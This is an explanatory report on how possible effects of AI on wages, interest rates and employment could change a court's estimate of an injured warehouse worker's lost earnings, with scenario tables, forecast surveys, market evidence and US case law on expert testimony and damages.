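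The simulations have only one kind of worker, so a wage collapse cuts pay in every job by the same proportion. If warehouse and desk pay both fell by 64% from year 11, the warehouse worker's loss would shrink to about $144,900. In an extension where workers have different skills, a shrinking group earns more and more while AI devalues the labour of most others, so his claim would depend on which of his two jobs stayed hard to automate.

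If the 25% fall in desk pay lasted from year 11 to year 20 and then reversed, his loss would be about $321,300, less than if the fall were permanent.

### When pay follows the cost of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work, including physical work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts, which need not expand for the economy to keep growing. In his model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, and people may keep some of the supplementary work.

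Under these assumptions, pay tends towards the cost of the computing needed to copy a person's work, or less. Workers earn the most by specialising in the work that is most expensive for machines to copy, so an injury that prevents them from doing that work can be costly. Suppose machines could do a year of warehouse work for $40,000 and a year of desk work for $10,000. A warehouse worker who could no longer lift and moved to a desk job would then lose $30,000 a year.

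In Restrepo's model, labour's share of total income tends to zero, but total wages are still at least as high as before AGI. Restrepo argues that workers as a group could always go on producing without AI, so a competitive economy must pay them in total at least what that would earn. An individual's pay can still fall. Wages adjust gradually when computing power limits automation, but when the limit is knowing how to automate a task, pay for a skill can drop suddenly once machines learn the last task that needed it. A sudden fall in desk pay in year 11 resembles the second case.

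Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that workers would gain. They note that Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no automation, while today's economy is already partly automated. Growth may also depend, they add, on resources that neither labour nor computing can supply, such as rare minerals. They expect a slow transition, partly because machines can cost more than people even where automation is technically possible. They cite an analysis of computer vision estimating that, for tasks machines could already do, employing people would stay cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

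### When some tasks stay scarce

Other models give more weight to what machines cannot yet do. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) treats tasks as links in a chain, so even if machines produced an infinite amount of every task except one, that one would still limit total output. If past patterns of automation continue, American growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 in the model. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last human tasks.

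Labour's share of income depends on whether machines ever take over the last human tasks. In a talk at Princeton, Jones and Tonetti (2026) gave three cases: the share falls to zero if machines take over every task, approaches 100% if people permanently keep some tasks, and stays near two thirds if human tasks dwindle but never vanish.

Physical tasks may well be the last to be automated. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that human labour persists if even one essential physical task is impossible to automate, or if computing power stays finite and automating such tasks is expensive enough. A similar effect can occur within a single job. In *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026), automating some of a worker's tasks can raise labour income because the worker has more time for the remaining tasks, which become more valuable.

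If warehouse work contained such tasks, the warehouse worker's claim could rise even if desk jobs were unharmed. For example, if scarce physical skills raised warehouse pay to $60,000 from year 11 and desk pay stayed at $40,000, he would lose $376,500, the same as if desk pay fell to $30,000.

### The warehouse worker in four futures

Four scenarios cover much of this ground. Each begins in year 11 and keeps the 1% net discount rate.

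| Scenario | Warehouse pay | Desk pay | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $50,000 | $40,000 | $235,600 |
| Desk pay falls | $50,000 | $30,000 | $376,500 |
| Office work collapses | $45,000 | $15,000 | $517,400 |
| No paid work for anyone | $0 | $0 | $94,700 |

In the "no change" scenario, pay in both jobs keeps up with general wage growth, which the expert could take from the official long-range assumptions that pension actuaries use. If office work collapses, desk pay falls by 62.5%, about as much as wages fall in Korinek and Suh's simulations, and displaced office workers compete for warehouse jobs, lowering pay there by 10%. If nobody has paid work, the warehouse worker loses nothing after year 10, because he would have earned nothing even with a healthy back.

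None of the models described here quite produces that last scenario, because in them pay falls only to what a machine earns or costs, which is more than nothing. The scenario is still useful as a limit, since it shows that the most extreme forecast about AI leads to the smallest award.

If the expert gives the scenarios weights of 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%, in the order of the table, the weighted mean is about $292,000. The median stays at $235,600, because the cumulative weight reaches 50% at that loss when the results are ranked from smallest to largest. This is also the most likely figure. AI therefore adds $56,400 to the award if the court uses the mean, and nothing if it uses the median or the most likely figure. The legal system determines which of these a court may award.

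Each scenario changes the yearly loss by a multiple of $10,000, and $10,000 a year from year 11 is worth $140,900 today. The mean therefore has a short formula:

Mean loss = $235,600 + $140,900 × (*d* + 2*c* − *n*)

where *d* is the weight on desk pay falling, *c* the weight on office work collapsing, and *n* the weight on no paid work for anyone. The table shows how other weights change the result.

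| No change | Desk pay falls | Office work collapses | No paid work | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | $235,600 | $235,600 |
| 75% | 10% | 5% | 10% | $249,700 | $235,600 |
| 70% | 20% | 5% | 5% | $270,800 | $235,600 |
| 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% | $292,000 | $235,600 |
| 30% | 40% | 25% | 5% | $355,400 | $376,500 |
| 30% | 20% | 10% | 40% | $235,600 | $235,600 |

The timing of the changes affects the mean about as much as the weights do. With the original weights, the mean would be about $310,400 if the changes came in year 6 and $257,700 if they came in year 21.

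The mean is the best single estimate of the loss if the weights are right. The usual argument for paying it is that overpayments and underpayments balance over many claims, but this is weaker here because similar claims would all be underpaid or all be overpaid. If every injured worker with a similar claim received $292,000, each would be $84,500 short if desk pay then fell by 25%, or have $56,400 too much if nothing changed.

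### Where weights can come from

Karger and colleagues provide the most detailed expert probabilities. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed economists, AI professionals, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). On average, economists gave the slow scenario for 2030 a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters gave the slow scenario 45.0% and the rapid one 12.6%.

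These percentages do not translate directly into weights for the warehouse worker, because they describe what AI will be able to do, while his claim depends on what happens to pay. Suppose slow progress means no change, moderate progress means desk pay falls, and rapid progress is split evenly between a collapse of office work and no paid work. With the economists' percentages, the mean is about $312,000. If moderate progress reduced desk pay only one time in five, the mean would be about $259,000. The survey does not show which figure is closer, because pay is not one of its four main outcomes (economic growth, productivity, labour force participation and the concentration of wealth).

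The economists disagreed mainly about this second step. According to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), differences between the scenarios for AI progress accounted for only 5.2% of the variance in forecasts, while most of the variance came from different beliefs about the economic effects of a given level of AI. A better estimate of AI's future abilities would therefore do little to settle a dispute about the warehouse worker's pay.

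The survey does help with the more extreme scenarios. Even after rapid progress, the median economist expected 55.0% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050, compared with 59.2% after slow progress, a difference of around 10 million people. In the rapid scenario, the pooled forecasts gave about a one in seven chance that participation would fall below 45%. Multiplying that by the 14% chance of rapid progress gives a probability of about 2% for rapid progress and participation below 45%, which is still far from nobody working. On this evidence, the 10% weight on no paid work for anyone is too high. Cutting it to 1% and moving the other 9 percentage points to "no change" raises the mean from $292,000 to about $304,600.

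The forecasts for types of work point the other way. Economists expected that, under rapid AI progress, skilled-trade and industrial jobs would shrink from about 13% of the labour force to 8% by 2050, while business and analytical jobs would stay at around 20%. A defendant could therefore argue that the four scenarios omit the case where only warehouse pay falls. If it fell to $40,000 from year 11, the loss would be $94,700. Moving 20 points of weight from "no change" to this fifth scenario lowers the original mean to about $263,800. However, superforecasters and AI professionals expected business and analytical jobs to shrink too, and the economists put clerks among the occupations most likely to decline by 2030.

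Only 147 of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted completed the survey, and after screening the sample included 69 economists. The survey closed only a month after AI agents came into wide use at work, according to Dominski and colleagues, so a new survey might produce different odds.

Crowd forecasts are more current. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* collects predictions from anyone who registers and from five professional forecasters, and updates its figures as they revise their predictions. Its median forecast is that, compared with 2025, total American employment will be 1% higher in 2027, 0.5% lower in 2030 and 4% lower in 2035. BLS, by contrast, projects that employment will grow over the decade. The crowd also expects median wages to grow, the working week to shorten by about two hours by 2035, and unemployment among new graduates to almost double.

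Exposure scores based on language models rate warehouse work as low in exposure, but the hub's forecasters expect robots to start displacing warehouse workers by 2035. An expert who used the hub to justify a fall in office pay would have to explain why warehouse pay should stay unchanged.

Metaculus reports that its community forecasts have been well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. But it acknowledges that the labour questions look further ahead than most of the questions in that record. The forecasts end in 2035, before year 11 begins for someone injured in 2026. The hub's page also shows medians, which can leave out unlikely but expensive outcomes. In the warehouse worker's case, giving more extreme scenarios a 20% weight left the median unchanged at $235,600.

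### The objection that weights are invented

A weight of 30% is a judgment, because there are too few past cases of economies adopting AI to calculate how often desk pay fell. An expert paid by one side can therefore choose weights that produce the desired result. In the table of weights above, a plaintiff's expert could choose the row that gives $355,400 and a defendant's expert the row that gives $249,700, a difference of $105,700 with no arithmetic error by either.

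One reply is that the ordinary projection also uses weights, since it assigns 100% to "no change" and zero to everything else. Few of the economists or forecasters surveyed would defend that as a probability. This is a good reason to consider other futures, but it does not show that any particular set of weights is right.

A sensitivity table shows how the choice of weights affects the mean loss. Moving 10 percentage points of weight from "no change" to "desk pay falls" adds about $14,100 to the warehouse worker's mean loss, and moving them to "office work collapses" instead adds about $28,200. The experts can then concentrate on the weights that affect the result most, and the court can recalculate the mean with its own weights.

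Break-even weights can avoid the need for an exact probability. Suppose an insurer offers the warehouse worker $260,000 to settle, and both sides consider only "no change" and "desk pay falls". The expected loss exceeds the offer if the chance that desk pay falls is above about 17%. The two sides can disagree about whether that chance is 25% or 60% and still agree that the offer is too low. With the original weights of 30% on desk pay falling and 10% on office work collapsing, "no paid work for anyone" would need a weight of 50% to bring the mean back to $235,600. The economists' forecasts do not support a weight that high. Break-even weights work well for decisions such as whether to accept an offer, but they do not determine the amount of a court award.

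An expert can also report the loss under each scenario without weighting the scenarios. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) takes this approach for the whole economy. In one scenario, consumption falls because automation makes it harder for low-skilled workers to move into skilled jobs, existing equipment becomes obsolete quickly, and few people own the machines. In the other, consumption rises because productivity gains are larger and ownership is broader. Bayraktar assigns no probabilities but places the present American economy near the boundary between the two. Comparing the scenarios shows which assumptions change the result, and an expert can make the same kind of comparison for a claim.

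Presenting a range still requires judgment about how likely each scenario is. The four scenarios run from $94,700 to $517,400, and someone who saw only those two figures might settle on the midpoint, about $306,100. That is also the mean when all four scenarios have equal weights, including a 25% chance that nobody has paid work. Leaving out the two most extreme scenarios would narrow the range to between $235,600 and $376,500, but it would give both of them a weight of zero.

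## What market prices imply about future earnings

A market-implied estimate is a forecast inferred from the price of a bond or a share. Investors who misjudge the future lose their own money, so these prices reflect what people with something at stake expect. Scenario weights, by contrast, depend on the judgment of someone who, in a lawsuit, is usually paid by one of the parties. Most earnings projections already contain a market-implied estimate, because economists usually use bond-market interest rates to convert future pay into a sum today.

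### The yields behind an award

American economists often discount future earnings using the yields on Treasury bonds, because the injured person could invest the award in them with little risk of default. Some Treasury bonds, called TIPS, make payments that rise with consumer prices, so their yield is a real interest rate (the return after inflation). If TIPS yield 2% and wages grow 1% a year faster than prices, the net discount rate is about 1%, as in the warehouse worker's base case.

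At a net rate of 3%, his loss would be $183,300, compared with $235,600 at 1% and $270,000 at zero. Each extra point reduces the loss by about 12%. The same rate applies to uninjured and residual earnings, so each point would also reduce the award by about 12% for a worker with a total disability and the same 27 years ahead.

The net discount rate matters more for losses that come later. In Advocate Magazine's *Increasing value by reducing to present value*, $50,000 a year for 40 years is worth $2 million at a net rate of zero and $1,367,774 at 2%, nearly a third less. The rate especially affects the AI scenarios because most of their extra loss comes after year 10. Losing an additional $10,000 a year from year 11 adds $140,900 to the warehouse worker's claim at 1%, but about $98,000 at 3%.

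An economist who uses a single net rate does not have to forecast interest and wages separately. Bryan and Linke (1988) argued that nobody can predict either one decades ahead with reasonable certainty, but that the two move together predictably enough to make present values reliable. In some countries the government sets the rate, so courts there do not hear this argument in each case.

### The total-offset rule

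Some American courts went further and assumed that the two rates cancel. In *Beaulieu v. Elliott* (1967), the Supreme Court of Alaska held that judges should not reduce lost future wages to present value, because rising wages would offset the interest. Under this total-offset rule, the warehouse worker's loss is 27 × $10,000, or $270,000. Alaska's legislature later made reduction to present value the default, though the parties can still agree to use the *Beaulieu* rule.

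Pennsylvania adopted a different version. Eric Kaczkowski was 20 and studying computer operations when he died in a car accident. At the damages trial, the judge would not let an economist add 4% a year to his projected pay for inflation and productivity. The judge told the jury to discount his future earnings at 6% simple interest, and the jury awarded $30,000. In *Kaczkowski v. Bolubasz* (1980), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania called the refusal to consider such evidence an "ostrich-like stance" and held that economists could forecast inflation and productivity well enough for a court to use.

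*Barnes v. United States* describes the resulting formula: present wages, adjusted for productivity increases, multiplied by the years of work. Inflation and interest cancel, as the Superior Court of Pennsylvania (2015) explained, but productivity growth remains. The warehouse worker would receive about $157,500 under the old method, which assumed no wage growth and 6% simple interest. If productivity raised pay in both his jobs by 1% a year, he would receive about $311,300 under the new method, which would be equivalent to using a net discount rate of roughly −1%.

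The total offset rule is inexpensive to apply and predictable, and it gives experts one less issue to dispute. It overpays when the return on safe investments exceeds wage growth, and underpays when the return is lower. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to require it in federal cases in *Pfeifer* (1983). Because the rule uses no current information, awards would not reflect any effect of AI on interest rates or wage growth.

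### Why expecting transformative AI should raise interest rates

If bond yields already reflect what investors expect from AI, an expert might be able to read a forecast out of them. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, set out the case for doing so. The argument has five steps:

1. Transformative AI would either speed up economic growth enormously, to 30% a year or more, or cause human extinction.
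2. An extra dollar is worth less to people when they are richer. Those who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow.
3. People who expect to die soon also have little reason to save.
4. When people save less and borrow more, real interest rates rise.
5. Investors would see either outcome coming and trade on it, so long-term real rates would rise before the technology arrived.

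A standard formula called the Ramsey rule gives the size of the effect:

*r* = *ρ* + *g* ÷ *σ*

The real interest rate can be written as *r* = *ρ* + *σg*, where *ρ* is how much people prefer consuming now to consuming later, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *σ* measures how reluctant people are to shift consumption between years. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% a year gives 31%.

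Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates by comparing ten-year real interest rates with professional forecasts of growth over the same ten years, using data from up to 89 countries. Where possible, they took real rates from inflation-linked bonds, and they subtracted an estimate of government default risk. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. Changes in growth forecasts explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates, so other factors matter more in normal times. Chow and colleagues argue that a shock as large as transformative AI would outweigh those factors, but this argument rests on theory because no growth forecast in their data comes near 30%.

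Chow and colleagues first published the argument online in 2023, when real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors were badly underestimating it. Real yields have since risen, but only to historically ordinary levels. Thirty-year TIPS yielded roughly 2.5% in 2025, which implies growth of about 1.5% a year under the Ramsey rule with the same values for *ρ* and *σ*. Matthew Klein of the newsletter The Overshoot points out that real rates also rose in the productivity boom of the 1990s, and from a meaningfully higher starting point than today's. *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a Mercatus Center interview recorded in March, discusses why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not yet showing up in interest rates.

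### What yields did when new models came out

The level of interest rates depends on many things, so other economists have looked at how yields move when news about AI arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined Treasury yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. They should have risen if good news about AI makes investors expect faster growth.

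To check whether the fall in yields was due to chance, the economists measured the changes around 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. Over the 15 trading days on either side of a release, the fall was statistically significant, even after they corrected for testing many bonds at once. Over 30 days on either side, it was not significant after the correction. They also sorted the releases by whether forecasters on Metaculus then moved their expected date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases after which forecasters moved the date earlier and changed little around the other 13.

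Economists disagree about why. In the simplest model, which treats the whole economy as one household, each release would have lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the drop in expected growth adds up to almost 1.5 points. Andrews and Farboodi considered this surprisingly large and turned to other explanations.

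In Caleb Maresca's model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth jumps from 2% to 11% a year, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that this happens because AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets, while those who hold safe bonds may find their labour worth less and their future consumption lower. Maresca's earlier *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) reached the opposite result, with one-year interest rates of 10% to 16%. It assumed that AI's income would go to whoever was already wealthy when it arrived, which gives everyone a reason to compete for wealth beforehand. In both models, workers lose income to the owners of AI.

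The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* offers a different account, in which faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer. If so, the cost of insuring against an American default should fall around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in that cost. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which only their owners can run, but rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

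Real interest rates have risen this decade, but the rise does not appear to be the signal that Chow and colleagues were waiting for. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) studied the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Many estimates put it about one percentage point higher than in 2020. Over the three-day windows around AI news, however, each of the four estimates they examined fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the rise and Federal Reserve meetings for none of it, and they call the rise a puzzle.

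An expert therefore has no good reason to treat higher yields as evidence of an AI boom. The measured effect of AI news on the warehouse worker's claim is also small. If his net discount rate fell by the full 0.35 points, the claim would rise by about $11,300, or 5%.

### When growth does not reach wages

If yields rose because investors expected AI to speed up growth, economists who use a single net discount rate assume that wages would rise too. The usual reason is that better technology lets a worker produce more in an hour, so the employer can afford to pay more. An economist gave this reason in *Havens v. Tonner*, an earlier Pennsylvania case that the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania quoted at length, and added 3.5% a year to the plaintiff's pay on that basis.

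AI could weaken the link between real interest rates and wage growth by producing output without workers. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, output keeps growing while wages collapse, because workers are no longer scarce. Interest rates depend on how much people want to save, and shareholders whose incomes rise as wages fall may do most of the saving. Real rates could then rise with economic growth while pay did not. They could also rise because investors feared a catastrophe, which would give an expert no reason to project faster wage growth.

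The table shows the effect on the warehouse worker's claim. Both rates are adjusted for inflation and apply from the first year. Pay in both jobs changes at the same rate.

| What happens | Interest rate | Wage growth | Net rate, roughly | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 2% | 1% | 1% | $235,600 |
| Faster growth raises interest and wages | 4% | 3% | 1% | $235,600 |
| Faster growth raises interest only | 4% | 1% | 3% | $183,300 |
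| Interest rises and wages fall | 4% | −1% | 5% | $146,400 |
| Interest falls to zero and wages stop growing | 0% | 0% | 0% | $270,000 |

In the extreme case from the Ramsey rule, where the interest rate is 31%, his claim for the same injury would be about $243,000 if wages also grew by 30% a year and about $33,600 if they grew by 1%.

Which row applies depends on how much of the growth workers will receive, which bond yields don't show. An expert risks combining a yield that reflects one future with wage growth that reflects another. If AI had pushed real yields up to 4% by the day of the trial, an economist who used that yield with the 1% wage growth of past decades would cut the award by 22%. That could be right, but only if investors expected workers not to share in the growth. An economist who thinks the same boom would lift wages should use 3% wage growth, and the award would not change.

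The date of the yield also matters. A worker who buys long-term bonds with his award locks in that day's rates. If AI later raised both interest rates and wages, his bonds would keep paying the old rate while his lost wages grew faster than the court assumed. He could avoid this by holding short-term bonds and reinvesting, but then he would bear the risk of falling rates.

### Which companies investors expect to gain

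Share prices offer more detail than bond yields, since each company employs a different mix of workers. Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, tested whether investors distinguished between companies on this basis when ChatGPT was released. They estimated each listed company's exposure, meaning how much of its workforce did tasks that generative AI could handle. They then calculated the return on a hypothetical portfolio that held the most exposed companies and bet against the least exposed. It gained about 5% in the two weeks after the release. In a later version of the paper, they put the gain at 0.44% a day.

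Investors thus expected companies with exposed workers to become more valuable, but that alone is little evidence of how those workers will fare. A company can gain because AI makes its staff more productive or because it needs fewer of them. The economists distinguished the two by asking whether AI could do a job's core tasks or only its supplementary ones. Their evidence on hiring and profits after ChatGPT's release supported the replacement explanation. If so, part of the shareholders' 5% gain was money that the companies expected to stop paying in wages, and a rise in an employer's share price would be a poor reason to raise a clerk's projected pay.

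Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, used share prices to predict hiring. They measured weekly growth in the use of AI agents with data from OpenRouter, a service that connects users to hundreds of AI models. For each listed company, they estimated how closely its share price had moved with that growth over the previous 26 weeks, after allowing for movements in the overall stock market. They then counted the company's job advertisements.

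Companies whose shares rose more with agent use later had slower growth in job advertisements. For a company one standard deviation above average, growth was 2.1% lower over the next six months and 3.2% lower over nine. After Anthropic released a much more capable version of its coding agent, Claude Code, in September 2025, the six-month gap was 4.7%. The gap was concentrated in junior posts, and the economists could not distinguish it from zero for jobs that asked for at least six years' experience. Advertised wages did not fall. Once the economists controlled for company characteristics, occupational exposure scores such as those of Eloundou and colleagues added little to the prediction.

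This is some of the best evidence that investors' expectations contain information about work, and it agrees with the payroll records, in which young people in exposed jobs fared worst. It strengthens the case for allowing the warehouse worker a longer search for his first desk job, but it does not support cutting desk pay. The sample covers only listed companies, which placed about 18% of the advertisements in the database, and the evidence predicts hiring over months rather than decades.

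Chow and colleagues give further reasons to be cautious about inferring AI forecasts from share prices. The companies that profit from AI may not be listed, and a government might take over a firm that built transformative AI. Faster growth would raise future profits but also the interest rate at which investors discount them, so the average share price could rise or fall.

### Shiller's missing markets

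An expert in the warehouse worker's case would most like to see the price of a claim on office workers' pay up to 2053. Robert Shiller, a Yale economist, proposed such markets in *Macro Markets* (1993). Investors would trade securities whose annual payouts tracked an index of a group's income, such as a country's national income or the earnings of an occupation. In *The New Financial Order* (2003), he added livelihood insurance, which would pay workers if the income index for their occupation fell over the long term. Because payments would depend on the index and not on the worker's own pay, the insurance would give workers no reason to work less.

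Such a price would be useful in court. Suppose a claim on clerks' pay for the next 27 years cost 10% less than an equivalent claim on everyone's pay. An economist could lower the warehouse worker's residual earnings by 10%, which would raise his loss by about $94,200. Some of that 10% might compensate buyers for risk, so the economist would still have to estimate how much of it reflected buyers' forecast of clerks' pay.

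No occupation has a market where workers can insure against a fall in its pay, partly for practical reasons. A seller would have to promise to pay clerks if clerks' pay collapsed, and every clerk would then claim at once. An ordinary insurer relies on most customers not claiming in the same year. The people most eager to buy would be those who had already seen their employer testing software to do their work.

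A suitable index is hard to build. Telemarketers' average pay rose by 22% between 2019 and 2024 while their number halved, so insurance tied to average pay would have paid nothing to those who lost their jobs. An index that followed the same people after they left the occupation would be closer to what a court wants to know. Shiller also argued for measuring changes in the same individuals. Somebody would have to keep such records for every occupation and decide what to do when an occupation split in two or changed its name.

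Claims on a whole economy are easier to define. Kamstra and Shiller proposed in 2009 that governments issue "trills", securities that would pay a trillionth of a country's annual output each year. A market in trills would reveal investors' growth expectations but not how much of that growth would go to wages, which is the number missing from the table above.

### What an expert can take from markets

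Markets supply the interest rate better than any other input, because the injured person can invest at that rate. The gap between the yields on ordinary Treasury bonds and TIPS of the same maturity also provides a forecast of inflation. The longest Treasury bonds run for 30 years, which covers the warehouse worker's 27. The girl in the *CCC* case would have worked until 2083, and an American court with a similar claim would have no bond yield for the later decades.

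Average wage growth has no market price, so the expert has to take it from official projections or past data and check that it is consistent with long-term bond yields. An expert who assumes that AI will make wages grow by 5% a year should be able to explain why those yields are not higher. The court would not need to forecast wage growth if the defendant paid in instalments that rose with wages.

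Markets don't price the gap between warehouse and desk pay, the chance of finding a first office job at 35, or how many years a person will work. Those inputs matter most in this claim. A half-point error in the interest rate changes the warehouse worker's loss by about 6%, while a 25% fall in desk pay from year 11 raises it by 60%.

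## How American courts separate estimates from speculation

An office worker's future pay has no market price, so courts usually rely on expert witnesses to estimate it. In the United States, the judge first decides whether the jury may hear the expert's opinion. The plaintiff must then prove the loss with reasonable certainty, which requires more than speculation. A forecast about AI could fail either test.

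### Which experts a jury may hear

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in federal courts. Since December 2023, the party calling an expert has had to show that the testimony more likely than not meets four conditions:

- The expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury.
- The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- It comes from reliable principles and methods.
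- The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

The older rule listed similar conditions but did not specify who had to prove them or to what standard. Many judges let juries decide whether an expert had enough data or had applied a method properly, which the committee that drafted the amendment called a mistake. Allen and colleagues still quote the older wording in the newest edition of the Federal Judicial Center's manual, dated December 31, 2025, so a lawyer should get the rule's text elsewhere.

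Three Supreme Court decisions explain what makes expert testimony reliable. *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) made judges responsible for checking an expert's methods. The Court suggested asking whether anyone has tested the method, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often it produces errors, whether standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it.

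In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician's experts blamed workplace chemicals for his lung cancer, relying partly on research in which infant mice received very large doses. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude their testimony. It held that a judge may reject an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's own word (*ipse dixit*, Latin for "he himself said it"). *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), which involved a tyre-failure analyst, extended the judge's duty to screen expert testimony to experts who rely on experience or technical skill. The duty therefore covers vocational experts as well as economists.

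Appeals courts overturn these rulings only when the trial judge has abused their discretion. Two judges can therefore rule in opposite ways on similar testimony, and both rulings can stand. State courts, which hear most injury claims, have their own rules. *Loss of Future Earning Capacity* (2025), a note by the law firm Franklin & Prokopik, describes a Maryland test that closely follows the federal one.

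### Uncertain damage and uncertain amounts

A plaintiff does not have to prove the size of a loss with mathematical precision. In *Story Parchment Co. v. Paterson Parchment Paper Co.* (1931), a case about a conspiracy to monopolise the trade in vegetable parchment, an appeals court had thrown out the jury's award because the amount was speculative. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. It held that the bar on uncertain damages applies when the wrong may have caused no damage, but not when the damage is definite and only its size is in doubt.

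In *Bigelow v. RKO Radio Pictures* (1946), film distributors had conspired to keep new releases from a Chicago cinema, and the jury estimated the cinema's losses partly by comparing its revenue with a competitor's. The Supreme Court accepted the estimate, reasoning that a wrongdoer should bear the risk of uncertainty that the wrong created.

The warehouse worker's injury already costs him $10,000 a year, so a forecast about desk pay affects only the amount of his loss. If his desk job instead paid $50,000, the same as the warehouse, he would lose money only if desk pay later fell and his back kept him from returning to warehouse work. A 25% fall from year 11 would cost him about $176,100, but he would need the forecast to prove that he had any loss at all. *Bigelow* would help him less than it helped the cinema, because the defendant did not create the uncertainty about AI, though the worker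 could reply that the defendant made him dependent on desk work.

Even when the damage is definite, its amount may depend on a future event. Allen and colleagues explain that courts have traditionally treated an outcome as certain if they expect it and ignored it if they do not. In their example, a company loses the chance to sell a drug that would have made $2 billion if regulators approved it and lost $1 billion if they did not. If the chance of approval was 90%, a court might award the full $2 billion, although the expected value is $1.7 billion. If the chance was 40%, a court might award nothing, although the expected value is $200 million.

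Under this approach, a small change in probability could sharply change the warehouse worker's award. If the only possible futures were no change and a 25% fall in desk pay, he would receive $235,600 when the chance of the fall was 49% and $376,500 when it was 51%. His expected loss would barely differ, at about $304,600 and $307,500. Courts in some other countries avoid this jump by compensating people in proportion to the chance of the loss.

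### Pfeifer and the rough approximation

The main federal decision on projecting lost earnings is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jones & Laughlin Steel Corp. v. Pfeifer* (1983). Pfeifer had loaded coal barges for 19 years when a fall in 1978 left him able to do only light work. He had been earning $26,025 a year and had 12.5 years left until he turned 65, so the trial judge multiplied the two to get $325,312.50. From that, the judge subtracted $66,352 that Pfeifer could still earn at the minimum wage and about $33,000 that his employer had already paid in compensation. The judge did not adjust for future raises or interest, applying Pennsylvania's rule that inflation and interest cancel out.

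The Supreme Court unanimously sent the case back, because Pennsylvania's rule did not bind a court hearing a federal maritime claim and the judge had to choose a method deliberately. The first of two steps in the calculation it described is to estimate the worker's lost pay, starting from the wage at the time of injury. With sufficient proof, a trial court may raise that wage for individual factors, such as foreseeable promotions, and for societal factors, such as productivity growth in the worker's industry. The Supreme Court accepted in a footnote that a worker might have been expected to change occupation completely. It discussed forces that raise wages, but its reasoning should also allow a party to prove that a foreseeable force, such as AI, will lower them.

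The second step is to discount the lost pay to its value today, using the after-tax return on the safest investments. Both steps have to treat inflation the same way. A court can forecast inflation, include it in future pay and discount at the market interest rate. The Supreme Court discouraged this, quoting another judge's warning against turning an accident trial into "a graduate seminar on economic forecasting". A court can also leave inflation out of both steps and use a lower rate. The Supreme Court said it would accept any rate from 1% to 3% if the judge explained the choice. Before deductions, Pfeifer's lost wages would be worth about $304,400 at 1% and $268,000 at 3%. The parties can also agree before trial that wage growth and interest cancel each other out.

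The Court accepted approximation because nobody can predict lost income with complete confidence, and it declined to impose one formula on every case. Evidence of a person's likely career is easier to find in some industries than in others, and the Court had too little data to judge whether pay in a given industry follows the national pattern. An expert who expects AI to affect office and warehouse work differently raises the same question of whether pay in each industry will follow that pattern.

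Pfeifer's future earnings were easier to project than most workers' because his industry's employment practices were fairly stable and his union contract provided for cost-of-living raises. The decision can help a plaintiff show that a forecast need not be exact, but it can also support a defendant's argument that economic forecasts should not take over the trial.

### Departing from the standard tables

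Judges have much more experience with worklife expectancy than with AI, and their rulings on it show what they expect of someone who departs from a standard projection. Ireland and Slesnick's *Legal Decisions Regarding Work-Life Expectancy in a Personal Injury Analysis* reviews 16 decisions, one from 1999 and the rest from 2008 to 2018. In these decisions, judges usually treated the figure in the standard tables as the default and departed from it only when there was good evidence against it. Ireland and Slesnick chose decisions they already knew about, so their review cannot show how often each kind of argument succeeds.

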